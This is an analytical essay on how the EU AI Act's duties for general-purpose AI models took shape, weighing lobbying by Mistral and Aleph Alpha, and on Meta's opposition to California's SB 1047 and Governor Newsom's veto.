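The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the Act's text as it stood in July 2026, lists four main duties for every developer of a GPAI model. The developer must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and test results, and show it to the authorities on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have refused to let developers train on their work. It must also publish a "sufficiently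 detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

Systemic-risk models carry further duties. A model is presumed to belong in this category at 10^25 FLOP, but under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a smaller model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. A developer above that threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission makes the final decision, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

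artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, another online copy of the Act, lists the extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks. An explanatory passage, the European Commission's *Recital 114*, adds that the developer should carry out the necessary evaluations before it first puts the model on the market, using its own staff or independent testers "as appropriate".

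These duties extend to risks that arise during a model's development. But the Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, so it is unclear how far the duties cover accidents in internal testing.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for downstream firms. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

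The Commission's AI Office interpreted the exemption narrowly in guidelines it issued in 2025. According to Steptoe, the licence must let anyone use, alter and redistribute the model without payment or other restrictive conditions, and the developer may not make money from the model through arrangements such as dual licensing. The developer must also publish the model's weights, its architecture and a description of its capabilities and limits. Mistral could use the exemption for its free models, but not for the closed ones it sold to "sustain the business". Llama may not qualify because Meta restricts how people may use it, and the largest Llama 3.1 model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold anyway.

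Above that line, the law treats open and closed models alike, but it is harder to enforce against open ones. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Italy banned its app within 72 hours in early 2025, but people could still download the weights.

### Four positions, duty by duty

The start-ups' requests are harder to tabulate than the legal texts. Mensch opposed special legal duties on models, as did Aleph Alpha in its lobby papers. But in October 2023, Aleph Alpha signed a compromise plan that accepted several duties. The last column shows what that plan offered, and a dash means neither company is known to have offered anything.

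| Duty | Article 28b | Three governments' non-paper | Final Act | Aleph Alpha's fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Every model | Public model card for every model | Every model, except open ones below the systemic-risk tier | Every model |
| Identifying and reducing risks | Every model | Code of conduct on security against abuse | Systemic-risk models | Documentation of risks |
| Testing | Every model, with independent experts | Red-teaming results in the model card | Systemic-risk models, with outside testers "as appropriate" | Internal for every model, external for closed ones |
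| Checking training data for bias | Every model | Results of bias studies in the model card | No separate duty | Documentation of the data |
| Copyright | Public summary of protected training material, for generative models | None | Copyright policy and public summary of all training content, for every model | – |
| Energy | Measure and reduce use | None | Record use in the documentation | Document environmental impact |
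| Quality management and public registration | Every model | None | Neither, but developers must notify the Commission of systemic-risk models | – |
| Reporting serious incidents | None | None | Systemic-risk models | – |
| Heavier tier for some models | No | Opposed | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | Opposed a compute threshold |
| Penalties | Binding law | None at first | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | – |

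The Parliament lost the most on models below the threshold, which were the great majority. The compromise dropped its demands that their developers reduce foreseeable risks, check training data for bias, consult independent experts and run a quality-management system. Developers mainly had to provide documentation and respect copyright. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, writing on Verfassungsblog a few days after the deal, called these minimum standards "a tiger too toothless". He had wanted every developer to test its model for illegal content and secure it against attack, because correcting a fault once in the model costs less than correcting it in a thousand applications.

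If the software firm in the hiring example built its biased tool on a closed model below the threshold, the developer would have to explain the model's known limits but not look for bias. If the firm used an open model, it would have to rely on whatever the developer had published. Either way, the firm would do most of the compliance work, which is close to what Mensch had argued for. Article 28b, by contrast, would have made the developer examine its data first.

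Italy, France and Germany lost on the general principle, since the Act regulates models as such and backs the rules with fines. They had wanted an impact assessment before anyone designed a system of penalties, even after repeated breaches. The Act also has a second tier, which they had opposed.

Industry's clearest defeat was on copyright, where companies of every size failed to remove the requirement to summarise training content. Article 28b had required a summary only of protected material, and only from developers of generative models. The final Act requires the summary to cover all training content, adds the copyright policy and applies both duties even to open models. Meta had lobbied against the summary, and on 27 November six trade associations, including BSA and CCIA, wrote to the negotiators objecting to new copyright requirements.

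The defeat may have harmed them less than they feared. According to Steptoe, an account that follows the official template should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed". Mistral AI (2026) used the template for Ministral 3 3B, a small open model. The summary gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens and describes the sources in broad terms, such as publicly available datasets and user data. A competitor could not reconstruct the training set from this, although a copyright holder might find it a useful starting point.

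### The companies' verdicts

Mensch told Le Monde that "in its final form, the AI Act is perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis said, "The current version of the AI Act is fine," and attributed "significant improvements on the finish line" to a lot of work. Corporate Europe Observatory published both remarks in March 2024 as evidence that the companies had won.

These comments are good evidence that the companies could accept the result. It is less clear that the companies brought it about, because a chief executive has reason to reassure customers and investors once a law is settled, whoever shaped it. Mensch still complained in an interview that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets, presumably referring to the training summary. Andrulis's comment is more suggestive of company influence because it places the improvements late in the negotiations, but he did not say who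 was responsible for them.

Mensch's verdict also undercuts the warnings of 2023. Less than a year after O said that the Act could kill Mistral, Mensch, its chief executive, described binding rules on models as manageable. The two men do not contradict each other directly, because O was attacking stricter drafts. But the final Act still imposed binding duties on every GPAI model, so such duties were evidently not fatal in themselves.

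### Microsoft's €15 million

In February 2024, less than three months after the December compromise, Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral. Under the partnership, Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. The investment was about a seventh the size of Mistral's first funding round, but the news was awkward because Mistral had asked governments to protect a sovereign European industry from American dominance.

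The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the partnership was already being prepared while Mistral was lobbying. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's account of his reporting, many people involved in the Act had noticed that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the Parliament asked Commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency and conflicts of interest.

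The watchdog's article includes no response from Mistral, Microsoft or the two commissioners. It reports that the Commission announced a different inquiry, into whether the partnership might break EU competition law. That inquiry could establish whether Microsoft had gained too much control over a rival, but not on whose behalf Mistral had lobbied.

The tiered compromise of October 2023 would have put its heaviest duties on companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft's main AI partner, and spared Mistral. By opposing two tiers, the French and German governments were also defending an exemption for Mistral's largest competitors, which is puzzling and explains part of the suspicion.

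Some explanations do not involve Microsoft. The three governments feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if a code of conduct bound only the big American ones, according to The Decoder. Mistral also intended to build much larger models, which would put it above any threshold within a few years. In March 2023, before Mistral existed, Microsoft had asked the Commission to concentrate on applications, so the two companies could have wanted the same thing without coordinating. If the talks with Microsoft did overlap with the lobbying, Mistral had a conflict of interest that it could have disclosed to officials, but the overlap would not prove that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying.

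### Did the two start-ups tip the scales?

Corporate Europe Observatory's central claim is that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". Whether it did depends heavily on which text one takes as the starting point.

The final Act is much weaker than the Parliament's Article 28b. But the Parliament had already given up equal rules for every model by the trilogue of 24 October, two weeks before France, Germany and Italy rejected the compromise. The governments' common position from December 2022 left the treatment of general-purpose systems to later legislation, so almost any agreement with the Parliament would have weakened Article 28b. The start-ups may have contributed to the Parliament's concession, since Aleph Alpha was meeting ministers from June, but no published document shows that they did.

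Spain's draft of 5 November is a better baseline, because it was under discussion when the three governments objected. The final Act has the same two tiers and largely the same duties. It replaced the audits that Spain proposed for the most powerful models with evaluations that a company can partly conduct itself, and it replaced registration with notification. However, the Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, and it is more detailed on cybersecurity.

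On this comparison, the governments' opposition in November gained the start-ups little beyond softer audits. The open-source exemption was valuable to Mistral, but Open Future and its allies had also campaigned for lighter duties on open developers. The threshold was not necessarily set high to favour Mistral's existing models, either. The Future Society did not include Mistral among the private developers it listed at 10^24 FLOP and above, so even a threshold ten times lower would probably not have covered the company at first.

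The revolt itself is easier to connect with the companies. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* describes the non-paper as a retreat from a tiered approach that negotiators had already agreed, and Agence Europe called it a U-turn. Within about two weeks, the governments had either changed their position or revealed an objection they already had. Aleph Alpha had access to the German government and had made a written request that closely resembled the German position. There is evidence that Mistral had access to the French government and argued its case publicly, but no request from Mistral to that government has been published.

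Industrial policy could explain much of this without any lobbying. The non-paper called for rules under which "European players can emerge and carry our voice and values" in a global race, and it criticised administrative burdens on companies. A minister who wanted a national AI champion might have written those words without meeting Mensch or Andrulis. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because governments need a company to champion and usually ask it what would help. France and Germany would have had much less reason to resist if neither start-up had existed, but they might still have resisted if the start-ups had existed and not lobbied.

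Larger companies had been lobbying for longer, and they dominated the meetings in Brussels. In their letter of 27 November, the trade associations asked for "co-regulation" and attention to international forums, much like the proposals in the non-paper nine days earlier. The letter came too late to have caused the non-paper, but Microsoft and others had made similar arguments since the spring. The larger companies' influence on the French and German change of position is less visible than the start-ups', and if Bertuzzi's sources were right, the larger companies were lobbying less by then.

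There is little evidence that the US government was responsible. The non-paper based its code of conduct partly on G7 principles, but France, Germany and Italy belong to the G7 as well as the United States. It is also unclear why American pressure would have worked on those three governments and not on Spain.

The European elections due in June 2024 help explain why the negotiators reached a deal. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, and with one more government they could have blocked the Act in the Council. The Parliament could have refused a text without binding rules. With so little time left, either side risked losing the whole law if it held out, and the result was between their positions.

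The watchdog's claim is therefore too strong when applied to the Act as a whole. Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably helped turn their governments against the tiered compromise, though the evidence is better for Germany than for France. But the governments accepted most of that compromise a month later.

### How the threshold aged

Few models were above 10^25 FLOP when the negotiators chose that threshold. Hacker thought that GPT-4 was above it, along with perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two others. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only one. Later estimates by the research group Epoch AI support Hacker's view. They put four models announced by the time of the deal at or above the threshold: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Inflection-2.

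By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models from 12 developers and could not rule out another 22. The total has certainly grown since, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. The European Commission estimates that training at this scale costs tens of millions, which any well-funded start-up can afford.

The growth matters because the Act defines models with systemic risk as those among the most capable of their time, but the 10^25 threshold is fixed. As developers use more computing power, models that are no longer exceptional also exceed it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would bear the upper tier's extra duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that a threshold suited to a handful of models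 might soon stop fitting the Act's definition.

The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and can do so without a new law. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. Epoch AI concluded from its forecasts that regulators will have to either raise such thresholds over time or supervise many models.

Mistral is the only European company among the 12 developers. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, which came out in the same month as the Microsoft investment, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25. If the first figure is right, Mistral crossed the threshold within three months of a deal that had seemed to exempt it. Both estimates are rough. Epoch AI derived the first from the cost of training and the price of renting processors. The second relies partly on test scores, a method that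 is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an overestimate of that size would put Mistral Large 2 just below the threshold.

It is also unclear whether Mistral Large 3, released with open weights in December 2025, crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, a page of legal documentation, classifies it as a "General Purpose AI Model", without a systemic-risk label. Mistral AI trained the model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 processors. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 3,000 processors would reach the threshold in about 97 days, so a three-month training run would fall just short of it and a four-month run would exceed it.

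## Meta and the fight over California's SB 1047, 2024

On 7 February 2024, two months after the European deal, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047. The bill regulated AI models themselves, though it covered only the most expensive models and the gravest harms. Meta opposed it openly. Both houses of California's legislature passed it by wide margins that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

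Critics and supporters often argued about different versions of the bill, because Wiener and the committees kept rewriting it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March and August.

### What the final text required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million worth of computing. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to change its behaviour. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Unmodified copies and models with smaller modifications counted as "covered model derivatives", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute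 thresholds, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation.

The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included equally severe damage by a model acting with little human oversight, if the conduct would be a crime when committed by a person. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

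Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms, including those that might arise after someone modified the model. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

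Reasonable care is a familiar standard from negligence law. A court applying it under SB 1047 would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

The attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for a later violation. For a model that barely exceeded the cost threshold, the maximum penalty was about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one, in addition to any damages.

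SB 1047 would not have covered a biased hiring tool, because the bill did not count discrimination as a critical harm. The legislature was considering a separate bill on that subject, AB 2930. But a criminal using a downloaded model was close to what Wiener had in mind, provided that the model was large enough and the damage catastrophic.

### How the text changed

| Version | Main features |
|---|---|
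| 20 March | Covered models above 10^26 FLOP and any model with similar expected performance, whatever it cost |
| 16 May, the text the Senate passed | Kept the performance test and let state officials change the compute threshold |
| 5 June | No performance test; a minimum training cost of $100 million; no duty to shut down copies released under a standard public licence |
| 20 June | A fixed line for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 FLOP; shutdown duty for derivatives only if the developer controls them; compulsory audits from 2028 |
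| 19 and 22 August | "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance"; a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning; no new enforcement division; no penalty of perjury; audits from 2026 |

The March wording, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have covered more models every year as training became more efficient. The $100 million minimum cost had the opposite effect, because developers could train ever more powerful models without reaching it as computing became cheaper. Understanding AI called the minimum a big concession by Wiener and said it might eventually make the bill toothless.

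The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) designed the changes of 20 June. It removed an exemption for models that their developers judged harmless, because developers would have had to make that judgement before training, when the model did not yet exist. The California Chamber of Commerce had called this requirement a "perpetual catch-22". The committee agreed with the criticism, but solved the problem by applying the duties to every covered model.

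In July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. In August, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee accepted changes that Anthropic and others had proposed, partly to accommodate open-source developers, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024). MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* describes the removal of the proposed enforcement agency as the biggest change. The amended bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with authority to approve changes to the compute thresholds.

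### Meta's letter

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter in June. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he supported the goal of developing the most capable models safely but had "significant concerns" about the bill. The newspaper described the letter as Meta's first public opposition to AI regulation at the state level.

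Sherman's first objection was that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He wrote that industry and governments were still working out how to test models for dangerous capabilities, and that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill contemplated.

He was right that the science was immature, but the final text did not require developers to pass an official test. Each developer would write its own testing procedure, taking account of industry practice and government guidance. The Assembly committee also pointed out that the required risk assessments broadly matched what the developers already claimed to do. Still, without agreed benchmarks, a developer could not be sure that a court would later accept its tests. The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in August reduced this legal uncertainty, because a careful developer could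 be wrong about a model without having broken the law.

Sherman also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Whether that complaint was fair depends on which obligation he meant and which version of the bill.

Sherman's third objection was that small firms would suffer because they build products on models that larger companies give away. Wiener replied, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both statements were accurate about the bill's direct effects, since almost no start-up could spend $100 million on training one model. But Sherman was describing an indirect effect. If Meta stopped releasing its largest models, a start-up that depended on them would lose access to future versions, even though the bill imposed no duties on it.

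The bill would not have covered any Llama model then available. Even Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July, reached only 38% of the compute threshold. Start-ups could therefore have fine-tuned and sold any existing Llama model without creating duties for themselves or Meta. The threshold for fine-tuning was also high for the time, at nearly four-fifths of the compute Meta had used to train Llama 3.1 from scratch.

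Meta objected because of how the bill could affect its next models, and it had reason to. Developers were quickly increasing their training compute, and reaching the bill's compute threshold would have taken less than three times the compute used to train Llama 3.1.

Apart from the complaint about open source, any large developer could have written the passages from Meta that were quoted in the press. Other opponents argued that California should regulate uses instead of models, some of them before Meta wrote, but the quoted passages do not include that argument.

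### Shutting down a model that anyone can copy

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can shut it down by refusing requests. It can also watch for suspicious customers, close their accounts and fix a weakness for everyone at once. Meta can do none of this with a copy of Llama on someone else's computer. A duty to shut down every copy would therefore have prevented Meta from releasing the weights of a covered model.

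The early drafts left open-source developers unsure whether they had a duty to stop downloaded copies of their models. The text of 5 June excluded models that people had obtained under a licence "not subject to separate negotiation", which describes a typical public licence. The California Chamber of Commerce found this wording too hard to interpret. The Assembly committee then removed derivatives outside the developer's control from the definition. Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the change released Meta from any duty to stop downloaded ones. "The open source community can rest easy," the committee wrote, because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The final text also limited the duty to covered models that the developer controls.

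SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to have their own means of switching off the resources a customer used to train or run models, if that customer had rented enough computing to train a covered model. This might have worried a few large users of open models, but it didn't require Meta to control anyone else's computer.

The problem of liability was harder to solve. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from derivatives as well as from the original model, and it could not release a model if copies modified by others would pose an unreasonable risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers could be liable for harm from models "they directly control", but that limit applied to the shutdown duty, not to the duty of reasonable care.

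Fine-tuning makes that risk difficult to control, because someone who downloads Llama can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The bill made the original developer responsible for modified versions until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune the model, nearly a third of the minimum computing for a covered model. The Assembly committee supported the bill but doubted that a developer could answer for every modification below that threshold, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." It noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked specifications, while OpenAI's documentation indicated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million, could begin to change a model's behaviour. The committee's solution was to let regulators revise the threshold from 2027.

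Two other provisions would have burdened a company that releases weights. The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability to users in exchange for access, so Meta could not have used Llama's licence to pass on its liability. A court deciding whether Meta had taken reasonable care could also have compared its safeguards with those of its rivals. Most companies with comparably powerful models kept the weights private and could monitor their users in ways that Meta could not.

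The bill's final text may also have contained a drafting mistake in Meta's favour. Its definition of a fine-tuned derivative covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. At the 2024 price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, a literal reading would include only copies fine-tuned with about 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and would leave out nearly all real fine-tuning, including the cheap kind that removes safeguards. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, because the bill also required developers to test for the effects of later modifications. Even on the literal reading, Meta would have had to consider whether releasing the original model would "materially enable" a disaster.

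Understanding AI concluded in July that keeping the weights private might be the only way to comply. It compared Meta to a truck manufacturer required to certify that nobody would ever turn one of its trucks into a bomb. The comparison fitted the demand for "reasonable assurance" better than the later text, which required reasonable care. Under that later standard, a court might well have weighed a model's benefits, such as helping defenders find security flaws, against its dangers. But no court had ruled on such a case, and Meta's lawyers would have had to advise the company before one did.

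Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted that the bill might prevent some releases and approved of that. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he told Understanding AI. The disagreement was mostly about whether models dangerous enough to justify blocking their release were likely, and about who should bear the burden of the uncertainty.

### The coalition around Meta

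Meta also opposed the bill through the AI Alliance, which it had launched with IBM and more than 50 other founding members, including AMD, Intel, universities and Hugging Face. The AI Alliance first objected publicly in May 2024, before Sherman's letter, and later issued a statement in favour of a veto. It warned of "undue burdens" on open-source development that would leave start-ups with less access to advanced models and more dependent on proprietary ones. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported the alliance's central complaint, that companies have little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also criticised the bill publicly.

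Hugging Face also wrote to Wiener in August, together with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Their letter, published by Mozilla (2024), supported the aim of responsible development but asked for changes to protect the open-source community. Hugging Face had helped to found the AI Alliance, so the letter's signatories overlapped with that group. But Mozilla and EleutherAI had their own reasons to defend open development, and the letter was milder in tone than Meta's.

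Trade associations had been fighting the bill since February. In March, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, led a coalition that objected to regulating "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". The European companies had made the same argument in nearly the same words. In a coalition letter in May, SIIA (2024), a software industry association, said that the bill would impede open source by placing almost all liability on developers and ignoring the rest of the value chain. Others had therefore already raised Sherman's main themes when he wrote.

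The best-known advocate of regulating applications was Andrew Ng, the founder of the online education company DeepLearning.AI. In *The Problem With California's AI Bill*, published in TIME on 29 August 2024, he compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that lawmakers should regulate the blender and not the motor, because no motor manufacturer can guarantee that nobody will build a bomb. By then, SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety, and this duty covered only catastrophes to which their model had materially contributed.

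Ng was more persuasive about legal uncertainty. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, he imagined a developer who took sensible precautions and then faced a jury years later, when opinion about AI had changed. He also feared that lobbyists would capture the proposed enforcement division and that developers might go to prison for perjury if they wrongly certified compliance. The August amendments removed the division and the penalty of perjury. Ng acknowledged in TIME that some revisions had made the bill "less bad".

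More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from the incubator Y Combinator claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to a CalMatters report republished by Local News Matters. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, also opposed the bill. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Three of the six best open models were already Chinese, according to a ranking he had helped design. If he was right, start-ups would still have had good free models to build on, which weakens the claim that they would be left with nothing. But Meta would have had more reason to complain about losing ground to competitors that California could hardly regulate.

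### Letters from Congress

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. Her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) resembled Meta's in several ways. She called the tests and standards "significantly underdeveloped" and thought liability for other people's misuse would lead developers to stop releasing open models. She also wanted lawmakers to focus on harms that had already appeared, such as discrimination and misinformation, instead of hypothetical catastrophes.

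In arguing against SB 1047, Lofgren cited Meta's recent decision not to release an advanced multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) in Europe as evidence that companies might withhold models. The decision shows that Meta was willing to withhold a product from a regulated market, but a company that wants lighter rules also has a reason to make such threats credible.

Parts of Lofgren's letter were out of date. She wrote that the bill would require kill switches that let a developer turn off an AI system at any time, and that no entrepreneur would build on such a system. Seven weeks earlier, the Assembly committee had narrowed the shutdown requirement in order to protect people who download open models. Entrepreneurs who build on a closed model already take the risk that its owner will withdraw it.

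Eight members of Congress then urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024). Another congressional letter, addressed to the Speaker of California's Assembly and also published by House Science Committee Democrats, described AI safety as "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". These interventions gave Newsom, a Democrat, support within his own party if he chose to veto a bill written by Democratic legislators.

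### Wiener's supporters and the votes

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Future Society, which had estimated the costs of Europe's Article 28b, supported the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, did too. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) answered Li directly, calling the bill a "light touch and measured first step".

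Some Meta employees signed a letter supporting the bill, together with employees of OpenAI and Google, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of recklessness, liked the bill's protection for whistleblowers. He told CalMatters that companies could not be trusted to follow their own procedures once money and reputation were at stake. Meta, Google and Microsoft said little about the whistleblower protections in their letters, though they objected to much of the rest of the bill.

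Wiener said he supported open source and did not intend to shut it down. He called opponents' warning that companies would leave California a "tired argument", since the law would apply to any developer that offered its services to Californians. He recalled that technology companies had made the same threat over the state's privacy law in 2018 and then stayed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice thought liability itself frightened the industry, because software companies had rarely faced the standards that apply to other products.

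The Senate had passed its version on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly approved the final text on 28 August by 49 to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, although FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 votes in favour. The Senate confirmed it the next day by 29 to 9, according to the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

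Opposition had grown over the summer, even though most of the amendments favoured developers. But Meta and its allies had not come close to defeating the bill in either house, and their remaining hope was a veto by Governor Newsom.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) adopted part of the application argument. He objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. He added that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

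This describes the bill accurately, since the same duties would have applied to a covered model whether people used it to write birthday cards or run a power station. But Newsom did not explain how a rule about deployment would stop a criminal who downloads the weights.

His other main criticism was that the bill covered too little. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote, and a law that covered only the most expensive ones could give the public a "false sense of security". This was a serious weakness, because although regulators could lower the compute threshold from 2027, a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train would remain exempt until the legislature acted. The Assembly committee had foreseen that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be capable of critical harm.

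No developer of cheaper open models would have wanted a law based on Newsom's reasoning. A law based on "actual risks" regardless of size could cover Llama 3.1, which SB 1047 did not, and start-ups much smaller than Meta. The minimum cost that Newsom criticised was one of the main concessions Wiener had made to the industry.

Other passages in the message can't have pleased the companies. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and he thought that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce had argued instead that the matter belonged at the federal level.

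Newsom wanted rules to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. This argument was the closest to Sherman's complaint about missing benchmarks, but Newsom concluded that experts should supply the evidence, not that the state should leave models unregulated. A year later, Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, was more modest and did not require a shutdown capability, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

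Newsom's veto message does not mention open source, open weights, fine-tuned copies or the shutdown duty. He may have cared about these subjects and left them out, but the reasons he gave did not include Meta's most distinctive objection.

An override would have needed two-thirds of each house. The bill's 29 votes in the Senate were enough, but its 49 in the Assembly were five short, and the legislature let the veto stand.

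### Meta's share of the result

It is hard to give Meta's letter much credit for the veto because of the order of events. At an event in May, Newsom had already warned that if California regulated too much or chased "a shiny object", it could put itself "in a perilous position". By 7 June, Bloomberg Law was reporting that he had signalled he would veto any bill that overregulated AI. Meta's allies in the AI Alliance had gone public by then, so the company may have influenced the debate around him, but so may the trade associations, investors and founders who opposed the bill. Google and OpenAI also opposed it, and Newsom, who boasted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, had reasons to listen to all of them.

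Meta had a better chance of influencing the amendments, because they dealt with its main concern, the release of model weights. By 7 June, Wiener had promised that the shutdown requirement would not apply to open-source models and that their developers would not be responsible for heavily fine-tuned versions. He later thanked members of the open-source and AI communities for their criticism. But the Assembly committee quoted the Chamber of Commerce, not Meta, in explaining its change to the shutdown requirement, and Silicon Republic's report on the August changes named Anthropic. Meta probably mattered most as an example. It was the American company with the most to lose from rules on releasing weights, and the warning that start-ups would lose their free models would have been weak without Llama.

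Even without Meta's opposition, a veto was likely, because Governor Newsom was wary of the bill, and Pelosi and most of the industry opposed it. The companies' success was also limited, because Newsom had publicly committed to some form of safety rules for AI developers.

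## The EU rules take effect, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, five months before the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose AI took effect, Mensch called the Act "workable". Bertuzzi reported that Mensch saw bigger challenges in Europe's fragmented market and in how ambitiously European companies were adopting AI. Mensch also thought recent events in the United States should push Europe to develop its own AI faster.

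In early July, Mistral nevertheless joined a group of large European companies that asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. They wanted to postpone the obligations for GPAI models, due to take effect on 2 August 2025, and most of the rules for high-risk applications, due to take effect a year later.

The companies had a practical argument for delay, because the Act required the Code of Practice to be ready by 2 May and developers were still waiting for it a month before the rules for models took effect. The technical standards for high-risk applications were also late. But Mistral, which had argued in 2023 that Europe should regulate applications, was now asking to postpone the rules on applications too. In the hiring example, the delay would have left the model's developer with no binding duties until August 2027 and the software firm with none until August 2028.

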